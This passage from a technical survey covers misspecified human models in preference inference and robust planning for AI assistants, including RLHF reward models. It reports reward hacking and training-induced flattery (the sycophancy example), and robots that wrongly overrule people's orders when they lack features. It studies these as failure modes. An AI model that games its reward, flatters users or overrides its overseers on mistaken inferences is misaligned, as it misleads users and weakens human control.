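The bound depends heavily on $c$. In the example with the short-sighted person, if $\theta$ can lie between 1 and 4, $2/c$ is about 35. The KL divergence is 0.05, so the bound is 1.8, and the actual squared error is 0.62. If the assistant assumed $\beta = 5$ instead, $2/c$ would be about 8,900, because someone who almost always picks the better option reveals very little about how much better it is.

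Log-concavity also fails outright when an action becomes less attractive as $\theta$ rises and then becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up from the centre is worth the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$. Up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up might therefore have a very low $\theta$ or a very high one, and a small error in the human model can determine which one the assistant infers. Many ordinary actions fit two different goals in this way, such as walking towards a street that has both a bank and a bakery.

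The paper also bounds the KL divergence for two common biases. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. If the person's beliefs about transition probabilities differ from the model's by at most $\Delta$ in total, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta.$$

If the person discounts with $\gamma_h$ and the model with $\hat\gamma$, it is at most

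$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)(1-\gamma_h)}\,|\hat\gamma-\gamma_h|.$$

Multiplying either bound by $2/c$ gives a bound on the error in the inferred goal. Both bounds go to zero as the bias disappears, but they are very loose and contain the same squared horizon as the planning bounds. In the paper's grid experiments, which have five actions, rewards of up to 4 and $\gamma = 0.98$, the factor multiplying $\Delta$ is 100,000.

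The measured errors were much smaller. In those experiments, simulated people crossed an 8 × 4 grid towards a goal worth 3, past lava and a nearer stopping point worth 1, with a 30% chance of slipping at each step. Some underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted. In all three layouts, small KL divergences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. False beliefs about slipping caused larger errors in one layout than in the others, but they also changed behaviour more there, so the KL divergence was a better guide to the error than the size of the false belief.

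Results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad whose position is $\theta$. The simulated pilots either misjudged their engine power or had not finished learning to fly. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real players and trained a policy to imitate them. These players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this imitation policy into a near-optimal model, bringing it closer to the human policy, the error in the inferred pad position fell.

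This is encouraging, but mixing moves the model straight towards the truth, which real improvements to a human model may not do. Every task also had only one unknown number to infer.

### Goals that behaviour cannot tell apart

The distortion gets worse with more complicated goals. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) allowed any reward function over transitions and assumed unlimited data. They asked when the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, and when it ranks all policies in the same order. They examined three human models: a person who always acts optimally, Boltzmann rationality, and maximum causal entropy, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

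| Assistant's model of the person | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the weight on the bonus is wrong |

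To meet the condition for Boltzmann rationality in the middle column, the person only has to favour the best actions and does not have to follow the exponential formula. The short-sighted person above narrowly fails the condition because they choose the better reward 49.5% of the time.

A wrong $\beta$ does not harm the ranking. Suppose the assistant correctly assumes that the person discounts at 0.9, but assumes $\beta = 0.4$ when the true value is 1. It then infers $\hat\theta = 3.15$. This is further from the true value of 2 than the earlier estimate of 1.21, but the assistant now correctly prefers the later reward. Squared distance is therefore a poor guide to whether the inferred goal is safe to pursue. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make this criticism of Hong and colleagues' result. They also object that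 the result assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, because some very different goals lead to identical behaviour. If the assistant assumes $\gamma = 0.9$, it can add to the inferred goal a loss of 900,000 now followed by a gain of 1,000,000 one step later. The two cancel, so the addition changes none of its predictions, and no recording of the person's behaviour can be evidence against it. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.91, the same pair is worth 10,000 and may outweigh everything they actually care about. Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem. A gain and a loss of 1,000,000 cancel on average if they are equally likely, but are worth 20,000 on average if the gain has a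 probability of 51%.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show that with any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 away from the correct one. On their scale, a distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and most unrelated pairs are near 0.5. In 2022 they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward, but left the question open. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), they found the result for discounting somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

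The 2024 paper proves that with small errors in observed behaviour, no continuous human model can guarantee any distance below 1, which is an even worse result. It is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure scales each goal to its own range and so ignores how strong the preferences are. For example, someone who very slightly prefers tea behaves almost identically to someone who very slightly prefers coffee, although their goals are opposite. Confusing the two counts as a complete failure, even though neither person loses much by getting the wrong drink.

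The results on discounting and dynamics are harder to dismiss, but they are also worst cases. They depend on goals that contain pairs of large rewards that cancel out, and one such pair is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that the problem with discounting disappears if only one transition can carry a reward. Such pairs could not occur in Hong and colleagues' grids either, because the only unknown was the value of one goal. An assistant can therefore tolerate some error in the discount factor if it already knows roughly what kind of goal to expect. The recordings cannot give it that knowledge, and its list of possible goals may leave out the right one, as in the example of the robot with the cup.

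Learning the human model from the same data as the goal does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that when both are learned together from a single stream of behaviour, a preference for the simplest combined explanation always admits degenerate answers that fit the data but miss what the person wants (cited in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

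### When the assistant can overrule the person

The inference method also affects how much damage a wrong model does. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The person's goal is a set of weights on features of the actions, and their orders are noisily rational. A robot with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys, because it learns the weights from many orders and can then recognise a bad order.

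If the robot uses the maximum-likelihood weights, a wrong $\beta$ has no effect on its actions, because the likelihood depends only on the product $\beta\theta$. A robot that assumes a $\beta$ twice as high as the real one infers weights half as large, and the same action comes out best. Another version of the robot averages all possible weights under its current belief. This is the best method when the model is right, but $\beta$ then sets how far each order moves the robot from its initial belief, so a wrong value can change its actions. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers might prefer the maximum-likelihood robot for this reason.

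Leaving out features is more dangerous than including irrelevant ones. In simulations with ten actions and a person who cared about ten features, a robot that lacked some of the features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When features are missing, part of each order depends on something the robot can't represent. The robot treats that part as noise, becomes too sure of the few weights it has, and overrules the person based on them. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to while it was learning, but still reached the full benefit in the end. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards too many features.

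Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem. If the robot fits its weights to a single order, it should nearly always agree with that order, since some set of weights will usually explain it. Their robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked how often it agreed with them in this way. If agreement was too low, it kept obeying. This robot did better than the standard one when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test relies on a property of maximum likelihood, and they did not know of a simple equivalent for the robot that averages over its beliefs.

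### Options the person never considered

To learn from a choice, an assistant also has to know what the alternatives were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because they did not notice the cheaper one. A robot that thinks they saw both infers that they like bright packaging and high prices. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that the shopper values the expensive bag 2 units more than the cheap one or 2 units less. With $\beta = 1$, each purchase multiplies the odds that they value it more by 7.4. After three shopping trips the odds have risen by a factor of about 400, even though the shopper noticed only one bag each time and so their purchases contain no information about which they prefer.

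Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of errors about which options a person had, using simulated grids with lava where the robot learned from a demonstrated path. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options. Median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. But for the worst kind, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2. With only 24 trials of each kind, a few extreme cases dominated that average.

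The worst kind of error about a person's options occurs when the robot's list omits some real options and the best path on it was not available to the person. Suppose a person can only choose between two long paths through lava and takes the slightly less bad one. If the robot's list leaves out the other path but includes several shorter, safer ones that were unavailable, the person appears to have chosen the longest path with the most lava. The robot then infers that the person likes long paths and lava, when the opposite is true.

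Some errors about which options a person had cancel out on average. This happens when the person would make the same choice from either the real set of options or the set the assistant assumes. If assuming the wrong set causes a loss, then swapping which set is real and which is assumed produces an equal gain. The expected regret is therefore zero if both cases are equally likely.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But the robot in the peanut example went wrong because it assumed too many options. Average regret was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus a better one that was unavailable to them. In a separate example, regret was 0.67 when the person considered only paths that ended at the goal but the robot assumed they had considered others. Assuming too large a choice set was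 still the safer mistake in these tests.

### Assuming the wrong bias

*Human irrationality* found that misunderstanding people's biases was a much bigger obstacle to learning what they want than the biases themselves. It measured how much probability the assistant gave to the true goal after watching simulated people with various biases. Assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$ lowered this probability by far more than it varied between biases when the assistant knew which bias each person had. In some cases the assistant would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial belief.

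Some biases made a person's goal easier to infer, as long as the assistant modelled the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible goals, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their goal, so an assistant with a correct model of that driver learned almost nothing about the goal. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. With a correct model of this second driver, the assistant typically gave the true goal a probability of about 50%, up from 25% before it had seen any driving.

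The assistant often did not need an exact description of the bias. An assistant that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even treating a short planning horizon as steep discounting helped. These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which concern the worst goal anyone could have, because the tests averaged over a short list of goals that included the right one.

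### Preference comparisons in language models

Developers of language models mostly learn what people want from comparisons. A labeller sees two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$ and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model $r$ using the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes maximum likelihood as the standard way to fit it. The developers then train the language model to score well under $r$, a procedure called RLHF.

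Several of the problems above are less serious here. The labeller compares finished responses, so discounting and beliefs about dynamics hardly matter. The labeller also has both options on the screen, though they may overlook something in them. If rewards are bounded, both options have a reasonable probability of being chosen, which rules out spikes like the one in the number-choosing example. A wrong $\beta$ only changes the scale of $r$, which has the same effect as training the language model harder or more gently. The stability bound is harder to carry over, because the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave when $r$ is a weighted sum of features but generally not when $r$ is a neural network.

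A more basic difficulty is that there may be no $r$ that fits. Suppose three equally large groups of labellers rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each group is consistent, but two thirds of all labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting reward gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, which is wrong by one sixth however many labels the developers collect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles and disagreement between labellers as ways people depart from the formula. It cites a proof that developers cannot identify the types of labellers from pairwise comparisons, and would need rankings of three or more responses to do so. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate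 reward model, has the same problem because it contains no rule for whose preferences count.

A reward model that fits people's preferences poorly can reverse the conclusion about which responses they favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, a to d, in which labellers' preferences include a cycle. They prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%. Averaged over the pairs that match a or b against c or d, labellers favour a and b, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives a and b the lower average score.

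Misfit also increases the amount of data needed for learning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that the number of random comparisons needed for $n$ responses grows roughly as $n \log n$ if the formula is exactly right, and as $n^2$ if it is wrong at all. For one example application, the paper estimates that the formula's probabilities are off by about 0.08. It does not conclude that RLHF is useless under such errors. The rates describe the limit of large samples, so they don't show how much misfit affects a given reward model.

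Even a reward model that predicts the labels well can cause problems when a language model is trained against it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking, where a language model scores well without pleasing people, as a case of making decisions with a misspecified model. The reward has to be accurate for the outputs that training leads the language model to produce, and those may be rare among the labelled examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the reward model's scores are extrapolations outside the labelled data.

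*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this distortion by splitting the learned reward into real acceptability and a spurious feature that labellers happened to reward. Training multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller $\lambda$ means harder training. Suppose a language model gives bad answers 49.5% of the time, good answers 49.5% and flattering ones 1%, and users would accept 20%, 80% and 30% of these respectively. Let $r$ be half the acceptance rate, plus 0.5 for flattery. This reward correctly ranks good answers above bad ones and goes wrong only on the rare flattering ones. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 68%. With $\lambda = 0.05$, three quarters of the answers are flattering and the acceptance rate falls to 42%.

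## Planning against a set of possible people

Every assistant discussed so far planned as if its single model of the human were correct. Designers who doubt the model can instead give the assistant a set of possible people, called an ambiguity set, and have it choose the plan with the best worst-case result across the set. Everyone in the set is then guaranteed at least that result.

This approach is based on the theory of robust Markov decision processes, in which the planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, gave the theory its modern form in 2005, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended it in 2013. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (November 2026), collects the main results and traces the model back to 1973.

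### From unknown transitions to unknown people

As long as the assistant knows the person's goal, it can use this theory almost unchanged. Each human policy $h$ makes the person part of an environment with transition probabilities $T_h$, so a set of human policies $\mathcal{H}$ becomes a set of transition probabilities. The assistant looks for the plan $\pi$ that attains

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\; V^{\pi,h},$$

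where $V^{\pi,h}$ is the expected return when the assistant follows $\pi$ and the person follows $h$. The inner minimum is the robust value of the plan.

The person's actions also affect the reward, and uncertainty about rewards and transitions together can be much harder to handle. Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst-case return of even a fixed plan can then be NP-hard, even when all the uncertainty is in a single state. The difficulty comes from multiplying an uncertain reward by an uncertain probability. Assistance with a known goal avoids this because the assistant knows the reward for each human action and is unsure only how likely the action is.

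### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose that the person's behaviour in one state places no limit on what they might do in another. This assumption is rectangularity, and it lets the planner find the least favourable behaviour one state at a time. Let $\mathcal{H}_s$ be the set of possible human policies in state $s$, and let $\pi_s$ and $h_s$ give the probabilities of the assistant's and the person's actions there. The robust Bellman equation is

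$$V(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\;\min_{h_s\in\mathcal{H}_s}\;\sum_{a^R,\,a^H}\pi_s(a^R)\,h_s(a^H)\Big[R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,V(s')\Big].$$

This equation differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum over $h_s$. If each $\mathcal{H}_s$ is closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members, the solution gives the best guarantee the assistant can obtain from each starting state. The plan that achieves this guarantee needs no memory of earlier steps.

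The plan may have to be random, though. Say a robot must open one of two doors at the same moment as a person heads for one of them, and earns 1 if the doors match. If the person might choose either door with any probability, always opening the same one guarantees nothing, while tossing a coin guarantees 0.5. An ordinary MDP never requires this. (When only one number about the person is unknown in a state, as here, the best robust plan never has to mix more than two actions there.)

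In many applications the person sees the assistant's action, such as a suggestion, before responding. If their response to one suggestion doesn't limit how they might respond to the others, the set of possible people is called sa-rectangular, where "sa" stands for state and action. If responses are independent only across states, the set is s-rectangular. With an sa-rectangular set, the assistant can work out the worst case for each action separately and pick the action whose worst case is best, so it doesn't need to randomise.

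Robust value iteration solves the equation by repetition:

1. Start with $V(s)=0$ in every state.
2. For each state and each assistant action, find the human response in the set that gives the lowest reward plus discounted future value.
3. Set the new $V(s)$ to the highest of these minimums.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

If the set is only s-rectangular, steps 2 and 3 merge into a small zero-sum game in each state. Every round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the error starts at no more than 10 and falls below 0.01 after 66 rounds. A plan computed from those values guarantees a total discounted reward within 0.18 of the most that any plan can guarantee.

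### Three shapes for the set

The result depends on which people the designers put in the set. They usually start from a nominal model $\hat h$, the assistant's single best estimate, and include everyone close enough to it. Data can inform how close is close enough, but choosing how to measure closeness requires an assumption about people.

Suppose a coding assistant proposes a change. Its nominal model assigns probability 0.7 to the programmer accepting the change, 0.2 to reworking it and 0.1 to rejecting it. Including all later consequences, these responses are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, so the nominal value of proposing is 0.8. A fourth response, in which the programmer merges half of the change and breaks the program, is worth −5 and has probability zero under the nominal model.

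| Set | Condition on the programmer | Worst case without the fourth response | Worst case with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Each probability within 0.1 of the nominal one | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| L1 | Probabilities differ by at most 0.2 in total | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| KL | Divergence from the nominal model at most 0.046 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

An interval set lets the probability of each action vary within its own range, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. It suits designers who have counted how often each action occurred. To find the worst case, the planner gives each action its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability starting with the most harmful action.

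An L1 set with a limit of 0.2 contains exactly the people whose actions one could match with the nominal model's at least nine times out of ten. The rest of the time they may do anything, so the planner moves 0.1 of probability from the best response to the worst, even if no one has ever observed the worst response.

A KL set, with the real person as the first argument of the divergence, contains nobody who does what the nominal model rules out. It assumes that the designers have already listed everything a person might do and are unsure only of the proportions. The least favourable person then picks each action with probability proportional to

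$$\hat h(a)\,\exp\big(-\eta\,V(a)\big),$$

where $V(a)$ is what the action is worth and the size of the set determines $\eta$. This is the formula for someone with default habits $\hat h$ and a negative rationality coefficient, so the planner is preparing for a person who leans slightly against their own interests.

The sets almost agree on the three familiar responses but differ on the fourth, which matters more than any of the others. Designers who prefer a KL set can reduce the problem by giving every conceivable action a small nominal probability. If they assign a probability of 0.001 to the programmer breaking the program, and subtract it from the probability of acceptance, the worst-case probability of breaking it is about 0.017 and the value falls to 0.64. But the result then depends on a nominal probability that the designers more or less made up.

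### A worst case that no consistent person would produce

In the two-step example, the person acting alone goes left at the first state, for a return of 0.5. Suppose the assistant knows only that the adherence level $\alpha$ lies between 0.4 and 0.9. It works backwards from the second state, where someone who ignores the suggestion chooses at random. Suggesting "right" in that state is worth $\alpha$, so it guarantees at least 0.4.

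In the first state, suggesting right gives a return of 0.5 if the person ignores the advice and at least 0.4 if they follow it. The least favourable person is therefore the one most likely to follow advice. With $\alpha = 0.9$, their worst-case return is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.41. Suggesting left gives 0.5 whatever the person does, so the robust assistant suggests left and leaves the person no worse off than they would be alone.

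The figure of 0.41 comes from a person who follows the first suggestion with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.4. If the probability of following a suggestion, $\alpha$, must be the same in both states, always suggesting right returns $0.5(1-\alpha)+\alpha^2$, which is lowest at $\alpha=0.4$, where it equals 0.46. This guarantee is higher than 0.41 but still below 0.5, so the decision stays the same.

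| Assumption about adherence | Least favourable person | Guarantee of always suggesting right |
|---|---|---|
| One constant α in [0.4, 0.9] | 0.4 in both states | 0.46 |
| A separate α in each state | 0.9, then 0.4 | 0.41 |

Rectangularity therefore allows people's worst-case behaviour to be inconsistent across situations, so that they are trusting or stubborn wherever that is harmful. Some people are like this, but people with a stable trait such as caution, forgetfulness or general faith in machines are not, and the guarantee for them is lower than it has to be.

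Whether $\alpha$ can vary between states can change what the assistant should do. Suppose the evidence puts $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1 at the first state and between 0.4 and 0.9 at the second. If the two values can differ independently, always suggesting right guarantees only 0.4, and the assistant should suggest left. If the same $\alpha$ applies to both states, it must lie in both intervals, so between 0.6 and 0.9. Always suggesting right then guarantees 0.56, and the assistant should do that.

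*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) develops this idea for any model in which a few unknown numbers determine many transition probabilities. Its example is a Mars rover whose chance of receiving a command depends on its position and on the unknown reliability of two satellite channels. Observations at every position give information about the same two numbers, so together they rule out combinations that each alone would allow. On standard test problems, this gave substantially tighter estimates than treating each transition separately.

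The resulting sets are not rectangular, so planning against them exactly is hard. Schnitzer and colleagues replace them with a series of larger sets that planners can handle. The tighter sets take longer to solve than the crude ones. Enlarging a set never invalidates a guarantee, because it only adds people to protect against. So 0.41 is also a valid, though pessimistic, guarantee for someone with a constant $\alpha$.

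### Why consistency is expensive

Without rectangularity, even checking a finished plan can be intractable. Grand-Clément proves this with an example in which the assistant has no decisions to make. A person wanders through $n$ rooms joined by one-way doors, and the reward is 1 whenever they are in the room where they started. The set contains every way of wandering in which, for each room, the probabilities of entering it from each of the other rooms and of staying in it add up to 1. This condition ties the rooms together, because raising the probability of entering a room from one of the others means lowering the probability of entering it from elsewhere or of staying in it.

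The least favourable person stays away from the starting room for as long as possible. The condition on the probabilities limits their average time away to $n$ steps, and the return reaches its lower bound, $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, only if they come back after exactly $n$ steps every time. To do so, they must visit every room once before coming back. Finding the worst case is therefore NP-hard, because it would show whether the building has such a tour, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Choosing the best plan against just two possible people, each with fixed and known habits, is also NP-hard in general.

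A more sophisticated form of the Bellman equation can't avoid the problem either. Grand-Clément shows that, for closed convex sets, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. Some problems can still be easy, like the two-step example, and the notes cover some special non-rectangular sets with good properties. One, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many times the transitions may depart from their nominal values, which would suit a person who is reliable apart from a few lapses.

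Rectangular planning is useful, however, when the person's policy can change. If the person may switch to a different policy in the set at every step, after seeing the current state, the worst case for a memoryless plan is exactly the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. So 0.41 is the correct guarantee for someone whose adherence can change between the first suggestion and the second. The same guarantee covers people who break the assumption of a fixed $h$ because they learn, tire or lose patience, provided that they stay inside the set at each step.

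Rectangular planning cannot reward the assistant for finding out whom it is helping. In the example of the robot and the two doors, suppose the person comes by every second step and a match earns a reward of 1 on the following step. If the person always uses the same door but the robot does not know which, it can toss a coin the first time and choose correctly from then on. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this guarantees an expected discounted reward of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for tossing a coin every time.

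But once the set also contains every mixture of the two habits, the best guarantee falls to 2.37. The set now includes someone who picks a door at random on each visit, and watching that person teaches the robot nothing. Designers who add mixtures to make planning tractable can in this way remove the whole benefit of observation. (The set with only two habits is s-rectangular, since the person is uncertain in just one state, but it is not convex. The robust Bellman equation then finds the best memoryless plan and misses the better one that learns.)

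### When the goal is hidden as well

An unknown goal is not hard in itself. Suppose the person's behaviour is known and does not depend on what they want, so that watching them reveals nothing. Only the reward is then uncertain. For each plan, let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the assistant takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the candidate goals are $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, and $R(s,a;\theta_i)$ is the expected reward under goal $\theta_i$, the assistant solves

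$$\max_{\mu,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad t\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,R(s,a;\theta_i)\;\text{ for every } i,$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the frequencies that some plan can produce. This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, and Grand-Clément shows that it needs no rectangularity. The return is linear in the reward, whereas it depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way.

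In assistance, the person's behaviour depends on their goal, which is how the assistant learns the goal. With a single human model, the assistant can update its belief about the goal after each action and plan as if that belief were part of the state. If the model is replaced with a set of human policies, the update fails because the assistant can no longer determine what its belief should be.

Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee and reaches for the right cupboard with probability $q$, which lies between 0.4 and 0.9. They reach for the tea three times. If $q=0.9$, the probability that they want tea is now 0.999. If $q=0.4$, it is 0.23. The conclusion from the same three observations therefore depends heavily on $q$, which also affects what the person will do next.

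A planner that tries to restore rectangularity by treating each combination of state and belief as a separate state, with its own worst case, is modeling a person whose habits depend on what the assistant believes about them. A real person with the same goal in the same situation behaves the same way whatever the assistant believes, so the worst cases for different beliefs must assume the same habits. This holds even if the person's habits under different goals are unrelated, because a belief covers several goals and updating it uses the person's habits under all of them.

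Being pessimistic about inference and prediction separately can also make a robot undervalue good plans. Suppose $q$ measures general attentiveness, so it is also the probability that the person remembers to turn off the stove. After the person reaches for the tea once, the robot considers fetching tea, which is worth 1 if they want it, and then checking the stove, which is worth 1 if they forgot it. The expected values of these steps are $q$ and $1-q$, so the plan has an expected value of 1 for every person in the set. A robot that assumes $q=0.4$ when it infers the goal and $q=0.9$ when it predicts whether the stove is off values the plan at 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. It would reject the plan in favor of one that guaranteed 0.6.

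The general theory of robust planning with hidden information gives an idea of how hard the full problem is. In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) study an agent that sees only part of the state while an adversary picks the transition probabilities from an sa-rectangular set at every step. They prove that this problem and a two-player game with hidden information can each be converted into the other in polynomial time, so results about either apply to both. The agent's objective is a logical condition, such as reaching a target or never entering a bad state.

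If the agent sees the whole state, deciding whether it can avoid a bad state with certainty takes time proportional to the size of the problem. If it sees only part of the state, the same question is EXPTIME-complete, which means every correct algorithm needs exponential time on some inputs. Whether such an agent can avoid the bad state with at least a given probability is undecidable, so no algorithm answers correctly in every case.

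These results are less serious for assistance than they sound, because returns there are usually discounted. At $\gamma=0.9$ and with rewards between 0 and 1, a planner that ignores everything after 66 steps misjudges the return by less than 0.01, and the shortened problem is decidable. It may still be far too large to solve, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Some of the difficulty would remain even without robustness, because ordinary partially observed problems are already undecidable when the aim is to reach a target with a given probability.

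The general theory does not provide an efficient method for planning against one consistent person with uncertain habits and a hidden goal. Such a method would have to overcome both obstacles. In practice, designers have to compromise. They can plan as if the person could be inconsistent and accept a low guarantee. They can reduce the set to a short list of candidate people, which leaves everyone between the candidates unprotected. Or they can infer the goal with the nominal model and plan robustly only for the person's next actions, but then the guarantee does not cover pursuing the wrong goal.

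### Ties among plans with the same worst case

A robust planner ranks plans only by their result for the least favourable person, so plans that differ only for other people tie. Such ties arise easily in assistance. Suppose $\alpha$ in the two-step example can be anything from 0 to 0.9 and the person is already at the second state. Someone who ignores all advice gets 0 on average whether the assistant suggests right or stays silent. Both choices therefore have a worst-case average of 0, and the planner has no reason to suggest right, even though this would help everyone who listens at all.

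In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) propose breaking ties between worst-case optimal plans by choosing one that is also best-effort, meaning that no other plan strictly dominates it. One plan strictly dominates another if its return is at least as high under every set of transition probabilities in the ambiguity set and higher under at least one. Abate and colleagues prove that a plan that is both worst-case optimal and best-effort always exists when the ambiguity set is s-rectangular. Their algorithm for finding one takes little more computation than robust value iteration.

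Their illustration has two actions in a starting state. The first leads to a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and the second with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is anywhere between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0, the agent never leaves the starting state, and every plan returns 0. But if $\xi$ is 0.5 and $\gamma=0.9$, always taking the second action returns 6.21 and always taking the first returns 4.5. The second action is better for every $\xi$ above 0, so always taking it is the only best-effort plan. (The caption of their figure names the other action, but the text and the formula both give this one.)

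At the second state of the two-step example, suggesting right strictly dominates silence, so a best-effort assistant suggests right. The best-effort rule also helps at the first state if $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Always suggesting right and suggesting left first both guarantee 0.5, but always suggesting right returns 0.86 for someone with $\alpha=0.9$, so a best-effort assistant chooses it.

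The tie-breaker is hard to object to because it doesn't lower the guaranteed return, but it does little when the worst cases are close rather than equal. If $\alpha$ can be as low as 0.499 and may differ between the two states, always suggesting right guarantees 0.4991 and suggesting left guarantees 0.5, so the assistant suggests left. The least favourable person gains 0.0009 from this choice, while someone who would have followed the assistant's advice nine times out of ten loses 0.36.

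## Recommendations that a person may not follow

Planning around a person whose behavior is uncertain is much easier when the assistant only gives advice and the main doubt is whether the person will follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) solve this case almost completely in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. They object that algorithms for doctors, merchants and warehouse workers usually recommend the best decisions as if everyone would carry them out. In a field experiment they cite, merchants overrode a decision tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%.

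### Mixing advice with habit

Their model extends the rule from the two-step example to any MDP. If $\pi$ is the assistant's recommendation policy and $b$ is the baseline policy, which is what the person does when not following the assistant, the person's actual policy is

$$h(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,b(a \mid s).$$

The model does not say why people ignore advice. Distrust, better information and a wish to save effort all look the same in it.

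The assistant's problem is to find the $\pi$ that gives $h$ the highest return, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call an adherence-aware MDP. They turn it into an ordinary MDP by treating each recommendation as an action with its own consequences:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s,a) = \alpha\,T(s' \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{a'} b(a' \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a'),$$

$$R_\alpha(s,a) = \alpha\,R(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{a'} b(a' \mid s)\,R(s,a').$$

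When the assistant recommends $a$, the person follows the recommendation with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise acts out of habit. Choosing what to recommend is a new problem with the same states and actions as the old one, so standard methods such as value iteration solve it just as quickly. The best advice is a fixed recommendation in each state, with no randomness or memory.

Adherence can also differ between states, or between recommendations in the same state. For example, a doctor may accept a small change of dose more readily than a large one. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), which studies hepatitis C treatment for patients who also have HIV, warns that rules designed for perfect adherence can give patients the wrong treatment when adherence differs between treatments. Suppose one drug cures 95% of the people who take it properly, but only 60% of patients do. Another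 cures 80% of the people who take it properly, and 90% of patients do. If neither drug helps anyone else, the first cures 57% of patients and the second cures 72%.

### A new treatment that the doctor handles badly

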